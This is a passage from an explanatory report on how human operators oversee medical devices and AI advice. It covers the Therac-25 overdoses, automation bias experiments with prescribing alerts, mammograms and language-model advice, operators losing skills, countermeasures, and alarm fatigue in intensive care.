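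The same thing seems to happen in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. That kept cancer rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The comparison is imperfect because the second session took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a study. But it would be odd if people tried harder in a study than when they thought a patient's health was at stake.

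*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People wanted much more evidence before they would report a target (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed (0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the evidence people wanted, so the true figure may be lower than 1.80. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and many clinicians never get such feedback.

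If this carries over to confirmation steps, d and f should both fall as p falls. Signal detection theory, the framework behind these studies, allows a rough estimate. In its simplest version, if faulty proposals look on average 2.07 standard deviations more suspicious than good ones, an operator who refuses 1% of good proposals would catch 40% of the faulty ones. If the operator becomes more reluctant to refuse, and refuses only 0.2% of good proposals, the detection rate drops to 21%. About eight of the ten faulty proposals in the second column would then pass instead of six, while false refusals would fall from 100 to 20.

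It is uncertain how far the low-prevalence effect carries over to confirming a device's proposals. The participants in these experiments searched images rather than approving a machine's proposals, and Caruso and colleagues found few studies with targets rarer than 1%, the range where a good medical device's errors would fall. Complacency may lower the detection rate further. Simple remedies may not help much, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

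### When operator and device fail together

Even if an operator's vigilance never changed, d would depend on p for another reason. Suppose 50 of the 100 faulty proposals come from calculation errors that look odd on the screen, and 50 from a bad sensor that makes everything look normal. The operator catches 80% of the first kind and none of the second, which gives the overall detection rate of 40%.

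The manufacturer now fixes the calculation errors, which are the ones that users notice and report. The error rate halves to 0.5%, but the detection rate, d, falls to zero. The number of errors reaching patients therefore falls from 60 to 50. Assuming that d stayed at 40% would have given an estimate of 30.

Multiplying the device's error rate by the operator's miss rate gives a reliable estimate of the errors that get past both only if the miss rate was measured on the errors the device still makes. A person and a device can fail on the same cases because they rely on the same reading, or because the case is hard for both. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers often build such systems to make better decisions than human experts, who then become the overseers. The experts can still be useful if their mistakes differ from the system's, and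 the paper cites cases where operators found a system's errors.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

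The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment into a metal target, and a filter spread the X-rays evenly. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. A third position held only a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. A strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position could severely burn or kill a patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

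In the original design, the operator positioned the patient and set the machine by hand in the treatment room, then went outside and typed the prescription and settings at a terminal. The software compared the two sets of values and displayed "verified" if they matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so before the first installation AECL let them press Return to copy the existing values. Operators could then complete the form by quickly pressing Return several times, but for those values the software was only comparing a copy with its original.

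The machine also stopped often, with messages such as "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a serious fault, the machine suspended treatment and required a complete reset. After a supposedly minor one, it only paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, few of which concerned patient safety. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

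| Accident | What the console showed | What the operator did next | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | No printed record | Not known | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose" and a pause | Pressed "P" four times | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Not known | Not known | Chronic skin ulcer; survived after surgery |
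| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54", a low dose and a pause | Pressed "P" once | Died five months later from the overdose |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | Ran to the patient | Died three weeks later from the overdose |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | No dose and a pause | Pressed "P" once | Died that April from complications related to the overdose |

The Tyler accidents are the best documented. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed Return to move through the other fields. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either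 too high or too low.

The console showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 the doctor had prescribed.

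The cause was a timing fault. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator changed the mode and finished editing within that time, the screen and the turntable switched to electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The beam was too intense for the detectors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading, and the operator and the machine received the same false information.

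Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same slip with another patient. This time the intercom worked. She heard the patient moan and ran into the room without pressing "P", but the first burst had already given him a fatal dose. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner credit the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, with reproducing it with the operator's help and discovering that it depended on fast editing.

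The second Yakima accident had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the software skipped its check of the turntable's position. The operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable still at the mirror. Each of the two bursts delivered perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 rads, when the whole session should have delivered 86.

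### What better confirmation could have prevented

The software faults and the missing interlocks explain the first burst in the Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident. At Tyler, every value on the screen was correct when the operator turned on the beam, so even a perfect check would have found nothing. Retyping every value might have prevented the overdose, but only because it would have taken longer than eight seconds. AECL's first remedy worked in roughly this way. The company told clinics to disable the cursor key, so that operators had to reset the machine and re-enter the whole prescription after a mistake.

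Patients received repeated bursts because operators could resume treatment by pressing the "proceed" key. In the second Yakima accident, pressing it roughly doubled the dose, although the first burst was already about 50 times what the doctor had ordered. A full reset might have spared patients the later bursts, but only if it had prompted someone to talk to them before resuming treatment. After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to require a reset after every dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

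The best evidence about the interlocks comes from the Therac-20, which contained the same editing fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses blew whenever new students started using it. The students edited in unusual ways that triggered the fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was injured.

Leveson and Turner conclude that the user interface "was really a side issue". This seems right for the first bursts, but less so for the repeats. Their own examples of convenience reducing safety include the Return key and the missing re-entry after mistakes. They note that coding errors were unusual among computer-related accidents, most of which came from faulty requirements. An operator may find faulty requirements even harder to catch, since the device is doing exactly what its designers specified.

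AECL's final plan, in July 1987, changed both the confirmation and the hardware. Every dose-related interruption now required the operator to re-enter all the settings, and clear messages replaced the error numbers. The operator had to hold down a foot switch while certain parts of the machine moved. A separate sensor displayed the turntable's position, which finally gave the operator some independent information. A new hardware circuit shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, whether or not the operator noticed it.

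In her retrospective *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson called it unrealistic to expect operators to check each value carefully before pressing Return. She argued that nobody can assign operators such checks without giving them a way to detect errors. Her design rule is that a safe state should be easy to reach and a dangerous one hard. The "proceed" key broke this rule because one press turned the beam back on.

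### Who takes the blame

A confirmation step also produces a record that a particular person approved the action. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in this kind of role, as the operator nearest to a failure, can take the moral and legal blame for it despite having had little power to prevent it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

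One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which led them to the wrong conclusion. In 2015, Tesla proposed something closer to a confirmation step, in which drivers would "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, nominally making each change the driver's decision.

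The Therac-25 does not fit the pattern, as Elish acknowledges. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and the manufacturer took the blame. She suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and partly because the operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients in pain. According to Leveson, some operators in later radiotherapy accidents were blamed even though they could not see or react to the error messages.

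Supporters of confirmation reply that somebody has to answer for what happens to a patient, and a machine can't. If no specific person approved a dose, the hospital, the manufacturer and the programmers can each blame the others. A named decision-maker has a reason to look carefully and the authority to refuse. US aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, even though designers and managers are also human.

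The reply also assumes that putting someone's name on a decision makes them feel responsible for it. In the drone experiment, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action did not make up the difference by holding the developer more responsible. The participants were online volunteers rating their feelings about an imaginary drone, so the result is weak evidence about nurses or legal liability. But it suggests that a signature without a real choice may not even produce the careful attention that is supposed to justify it.

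A hospital could divide accountability between the person at the bedside and other staff. It could hold the nurse responsible for accepting a rate that contradicted the written order, and a named engineer or manager responsible for sensor faults the nurse could not see.

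## Why operators stop checking: complacency and automation bias

A hospital can hold a nurse responsible for checking a pump's suggestions, but people may not be able to keep checking a device that is almost always right. Psychologists first measured this problem in a simulated cockpit. Medical researchers have since planted errors in prescribing software, mammogram scores and chatbot advice, and many users missed them. But the same people benefit when the advice is right, so experiments on wrong advice can't show whether the devices do more harm than good.

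### The cockpit experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

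After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer failures than people with the varying one. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So people could see the failures, but missed them when the steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention.

Hospital wards are more like the busy cockpit, because a nurse with a consultative pump has other patients to look after. A well-made pump also performs the same way hour after hour, and in the experiments that kind of steadiness went with poor detection. A less reliable pump would hardly be an improvement. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still did worse than people doing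 the task by hand.

### Looking away, and looking without seeing

The usual explanation for why operators stop checking is that their attention goes to other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. An operator who has some tasks to do by hand and others to monitor tends to favour the manual ones, because those stop if nobody does them.

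Eye-tracking experiments support this. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency, apparently because people can keep a display in view while thinking about something else.

Some people look at the right evidence and still accept the wrong answer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which participants followed incorrect advice after opening all the information they needed to reject it, a "looking but not seeing" effect. With the blood pressure pump, a nurse might take a cuff reading of 65 and then accept a dose increase that makes sense only if the pressure is 55, and a log of the nurse's actions would still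 show a correctly performed check.

### More automation, harder recovery

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that as automation increased, people tended to perform better while it worked but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in the first case and −0.34 in the second, where +1 means that performance always improved as automation increased and −1 that it always got worse. Situational awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), though several experiments found no such effect.

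The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings like these can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system.

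If the boundary is real, a consultative device, such as a pump that suggests a rate and waits for approval, is on the riskier side of it because the nurse no longer has to work out what to do. A monitor that only displays a pressure trend is on the safer side. The proposed explanation is that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. Pressing "accept" may not have the same benefit.

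### Why expertise and instructions help so little

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They find that automation bias also affects experts, novices and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

An experienced intensive care nurse can recognise a bad norepinephrine rate faster than a student can, but only if the nurse is examining the rate. In almost all of the nurse's experience with a reliable pump, the pump was right, and every check that finds nothing is further evidence that the next check is unnecessary. An instruction to "always verify" does not change that evidence or give the nurse more time.

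People probably differ in how prone they are to complacency. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online respondents about their attitudes to monitoring automation and how often they would check it in hypothetical situations. The correlation between the attitude score and complacency was −0.42, so the score accounted for about 18% of the variation. This is far from enough to justify choosing nurses by questionnaire, particularly because the participants did not monitor any automation.

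### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

Lyell and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to order medicines for nine patients. Every patient's list included one medicine unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

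For three patients, the system had no alerts. For three others, it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check with the reference.

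| Alerts | Cases where students missed the unsafe medicine | Cases where students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students' detection rate was 51% on their own, 92% with correct alerts and 22% with wrong ones. When the system gave no alert for a dangerous medicine, they did much worse than when they worked without it. They seem to have taken the missing alert as a sign that the medicine was safe, even though they had been explicitly told to check.

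Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made the bias worse. Apart from the interruptions, the students had only one task, whereas the cockpit participants became complacent only when they had several. Lyell and colleagues suggest that bias can occur in a single task if it is hard to verify that the automation is right. Looking up every medicine on a list is tedious even when it is the only task.

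Students with little prescribing experience missed about half the errors unaided, and experienced doctors might miss far fewer. The alerts were wrong in half the cases that had them. Students could have learned to distrust software this unreliable, but nine cases may be too few for that.

### Mammograms with wrong scores

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested how much experience protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They also saw ratings from a made-up system that they believed was a new AI product. Its ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

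| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points among the least experienced and by 37 among the most experienced, who still got more than half of these cases wrong.

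The experiment measures how strongly people respond to advice that they believe comes from a good system. Because the advice was fake, the results are not evidence about the quality of mammography software, then or now. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. A reader who is right about 80% of the time might sensibly defer to a system with that record.

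Evidence from ordinary care is rarer, but it points to a milder form of the same problem. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians therefore caught about 75% of the errors, a far higher share than in the mammogram experiment. This may be because an electrocardiogram is easier to verify than a BI-RADS rating and because the doctors were treating real patients.

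### Wrong advice from a language model

Chatbots give advice in fluent paragraphs, which could make an error harder to notice than a wrong number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors with AI training would be misled. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wanted to. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

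Physicians in the group with the planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores, despite their 20 hours of training. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could not mislead the rest, so the effect on physicians who used it was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

Both groups had access to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, included a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. If people were right half the time unaided, ten times the odds would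 make them right about 91% of the time.

### How biased readers can still do better

These experiments deliberately include far more wrong advice than a good device would give. To measure the combined effect of a real device's right and wrong advice, researchers have to compare patients' results with and without the device.

The largest such test in this area is a Swedish mammography trial with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. In the interim results, AI reduced the radiologists'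 reading workload by 44%.

This doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues. The numbers below are invented, but they give totals close to those in the Swedish trial. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the software marks 80 of the tumours and misses 20.

| | Tumours the software marks | Tumours the software misses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Radiologist alone detects | 63 | 11 | 74 |
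| Radiologist with software detects | 74 | 7 | 81 |

On the tumours that the software misses, the radiologist's detection rate drops from 55% to 35%. This is severe automation bias, and it means that four women have a cancer missed that the radiologist would have found alone. But 11 other women benefit from the software's marks, so an experiment that examined only wrong advice would measure the harm but not the overall gain.

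By a similar calculation, students in the prescribing experiment would miss 8.3% × (1 − q) + 77.8% × q of the unsafe medicines if the alerts failed in a share q of cases. This is less than the 49.1% they missed without alerts when q is below about 59%. If withholding a safe medicine counts as an equally bad error, the limit falls to about 33%. People may trust more reliable software more, so 77.8% could be too low. But even if students missed every unsafe medicine that had no alert, they would still miss fewer overall than without the software if the alerts failed in less than about 44% of cases.

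A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that failed often enough for automation bias to cancel its benefit. When the advice is reasonably good, the bias usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. The exceptions are rare errors with terrible consequences, since one missed lethal overdose can outweigh many small improvements.

Doctors can also rely on software too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the trial's 50 physicians, those with access to the model had a median score of 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without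 it. On those cases, doctors would have done better by copying the model's answers, so advising them to be more sceptical would have been a mistake.

Doctors in ordinary clinics also don't necessarily copy what a chatbot writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients a chatbot had already assessed with notes on patients it hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence that doctors would catch a wrong assessment, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

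### Carelessness or a sensible use of time?

Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention away from a highly reliable device may be rational. A nurse who spends less time on a reliable pump, for example, has more time for other patients. The word "complacency" nevertheless implies that the operator is at fault.

A small model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose each check of the pump costs c, measured in harm to patients who have to wait. Faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed fault does h units of harm per hour. If the nurse checks every T hours, a fault lasts T/2 hours on average before the nurse finds it. The expected cost per hour is then

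c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. A nurse who was right to check an unreliable pump every ten minutes should check the improved one about every 100 minutes. A nurse who drifts to checking once an hour may therefore still be checking too often.

Accepting a device's advice can also be reasonable. Suppose a radiologist thinks a shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows. If the software does not mark this shadow, the chance of cancer falls to about 1.2%, provided its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The radiologist is right to become less suspicious, even though this will occasionally lead to a missed cancer.

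A missed error does not prove that the operator was complacent. Merritt and colleagues consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from missed errors, because the outcome then defines the cause. Researchers can instead compare how often people check with how often they ideally would. In a laboratory, they can measure checking by tracking eye movements, and they can calculate the ideal because they set the failure rate and the rewards. In a hospital, hardly anyone knows the failure rate, let alone how to value the outcomes.

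In the cockpit experiments, people with the varying routine caught more failures than people with the constant one, even though both groups had the same steering and fuel tasks. Lack of time alone can't explain the difference. Checking less would still be a reasonable trade, though, if the people who caught more failures steered worse as a result.

"Looking but not seeing" is harder to defend as good time management, because the person has already spent the time looking. The students' behaviour is also harder to defend this way, because they had only one task, a drug reference available and instructions to use it. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be a real error of judgement.

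The distinction affects what a hospital should do. If nurses are checking too rarely, more checks would help. If they are already dividing their time sensibly, requiring more checks would take time from other patients, and making each check quicker would be better. In the model, a display that cuts a check from a minute to 15 seconds would justify checking twice as often.

### Losing the skill to take over

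A person who relies on a device for months may also become worse at the task itself. This matters most when the device enters its fallback mode and someone has to take over.

The best-known clinical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study compared the doctors' performance without AI before and after they had become used to working with it. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reports that the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors detected an adenoma fell from 28% to 22%.

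van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can depress unaided performance. But a before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI was the cause. The patients in the second period were different people, and they may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may have been busier, or may have performed more routine examinations on people at low risk. Without a similar group of doctors who never used AI, nobody can rule out a decline that would have happened anyway.

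Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, rather than because they had lost skill. Their attention could return within days, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing everyone repeatedly without it.

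A decline in unassisted performance also has to be weighed against the gain when AI is available. If AI raised the detection rate from 28% to a hypothetical 32%, patients would be better off on average unless doctors had to work without it more than 40% of the time. Patients whose colonoscopies took place while the system was down would still be worse off.

Evidence from outside medicine is less directly relevant. Van Zyl cites a study of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. In an essay-writing experiment, participants wrote worse after losing the AI assistant they had been using.

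Trainees could be at greater risk than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. When the pump stops automatic control, a nurse who has only ever accepted its suggestions lacks the experience of one who has adjusted norepinephrine by hand for ten years, and the hospital may not discover this until the pump fails.

### Which countermeasures work

Training and reminders are the easiest remedies to introduce, but Lyell and colleagues report little success from teaching people about automation bias, prompting them to verify, or exposing them to automation failures.

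Asking clinicians to judge a case before they see automated advice should make them think independently. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, then consulted a chatbot and ranked them again, more accurately. But every student made an initial ranking, so the results can't show whether doing so protected them from wrong advice.

An earlier experiment suggests that judging first gives only limited protection. Lyell and colleagues describe a study in which general practitioners chose drugs for patient cases, and wrong advice then led a significant number to change a correct answer to an incorrect one. Judging first still leaves a record of what the doctor thought, so a hospital can find out how often the advice changed a good decision into a bad one. But it takes time, which may be acceptable for a diagnosis but not for a pump that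 suggests a new rate every few minutes.

Another option is to display how uncertain the software is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. According to the trial description on Syfrah, three of the six recommendations each physician saw contained planted errors. One group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, then a colour showing the confidence of each recommendation, such as red for low. The other group saw only the recommendations.

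Because one group received both the accuracy figure and the colours, the comparison can't separate their effects. Colours can help only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A miscalibrated transducer would not lower the blood pressure pump's confidence in its suggestion, and a green label might make the nurse even less likely to take a cuff reading.

Explanations have a mixed record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that they can help physicians understand and verify a suggested diagnosis. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that complacency is more likely when people get no explanation of what the automation is doing. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is plausible,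 since a good explanation of a wrong answer is still persuasive. An explanation that points to something the clinician can check, such as a spot on a scan, is probably more useful than one that only sounds reasonable.

Varying the reliability of the automation had a large effect in the cockpit experiments, but manufacturers could not sell a pump that became unreliable every ten minutes. A hospital could get some of the same effect by inserting test failures. The pump would be programmed to suggest a wrong rate occasionally and to block delivery if the nurse accepted it. If 0.1% of the pump's suggestions were real faults and the hospital added another 1% as tests, a nurse would see about 110 faults in 10,000 suggestions instead of 10.

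The tests would also measure the detection rate, but the evidence that they would keep people alert is weak. Exposure to failures during training has not solved the problem, and people's reluctance to report rare targets has been hard to reduce, even when researchers added extra ones. The tests would also have to resemble the device's real faults, including plausible rates based on a bad sensor. They would also reduce trust in the device. A nurse who knows that some suggestions are deliberately wrong may hesitate over a correct one while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

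Giving the task back to the operator from time to time has better support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency, and reproduces the effect in a computer model of human performance. Doing the task by hand should also help operators keep their skills. With an autonomous blood pressure pump, nurses might set the rate by hand for part of a shift. Going by the small trials that compared closed-loop pumps with manual adjustment, each hour of practice would leave the patient's blood pressure outside the target range for about 20 extra minutes, so it would be safer to practise on a simulator or with patients who are nearly ready to stop the drug.

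## Alarms, alerts and alert fatigue

When a nurse stops checking a reliable pump, its alarms are still supposed to alert the nurse if something goes wrong. But hospital equipment sounds so many alarms, and so few of them need any action, that staff often respond slowly or not at all. Doctors respond to warnings in prescribing software in much the same way. Alert fatigue is this decline in response to frequent warnings, most of which need no action. The term describes only the behavior. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and the best remedy depends on the cause.

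### How a monitor produces an alarm

A bedside monitor measures vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen saturation, and compares each with a lower and an upper limit. If a value stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor displays a message or makes a sound. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, studied five adult intensive care units where the default limits for heart rate were 50 and 130 beats a minute. Alarms for abnormal heart rhythms instead use software that classifies the heart's electrical trace.

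Some alarms are false. A patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. Other alarms are correct but need no action, such as one that sounds because a crying child's heart rate is slightly above the limit.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video from a children's hospital to distinguish false alarms from correct alarms that needed no action. In intensive care, 95% of heart rate alarms were correct, but only 1% needed action. On a general ward, only 24% of oxygen alarms were correct. Better sensors would help with the oxygen alarms on the ward, but hardly at all with the heart rate alarms in intensive care.

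### Why accurate monitors give mostly false alarms

Even a good monitor will give mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Let r be the share of checks at which the patient really has the problem, s the monitor's sensitivity and c its specificity. The share of alarms that are real is then

sr / (sr + (1 − c)(1 − r))

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 90%, and the patient has the problem at 1% of checks. In 10,000 checks, the monitor detects 99 of the 100 real events. It also sounds an alarm at 10% of the 9,900 normal checks, which adds 990 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

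| Sensitivity | Specificity | Checks with a real event | Real alarms in 10,000 checks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 1% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| 100% | 90% | 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 1% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely change the result, while a specificity of 99% would make half the alarms real. The simplest way to raise specificity is to move the alarm limit further from normal, but then the monitor misses more real events.

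### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 187 alarms from their monitors in a 12-hour shift. Spending two minutes checking each one would take more than six hours.

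Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six types and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced an unusually weak signal in most of the electrodes' readings, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from the other patients were also false.

The share of alarms that were false was 97% for a slow rhythm starting in the lower chambers of the heart, 67% for asystole (no heartbeat) and 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. A nurse would have been right to take fibrillation alarms more seriously than the rest.

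The signal was too noisy to read in only about 9% of the false asystole alarms that Drew and colleagues checked for signal quality. In the other 91%, heartbeats were clearly visible in at least one of the seven available ECG leads, so the software could have avoided most of these alarms by using all seven.

### How quickly nurses respond

At worst, nobody responds to an alarm. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms, which none of the staff on the unit recalled hearing. One death can't show how often this happens or whether staff respond more slowly after many useless alarms.

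Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They then compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
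|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
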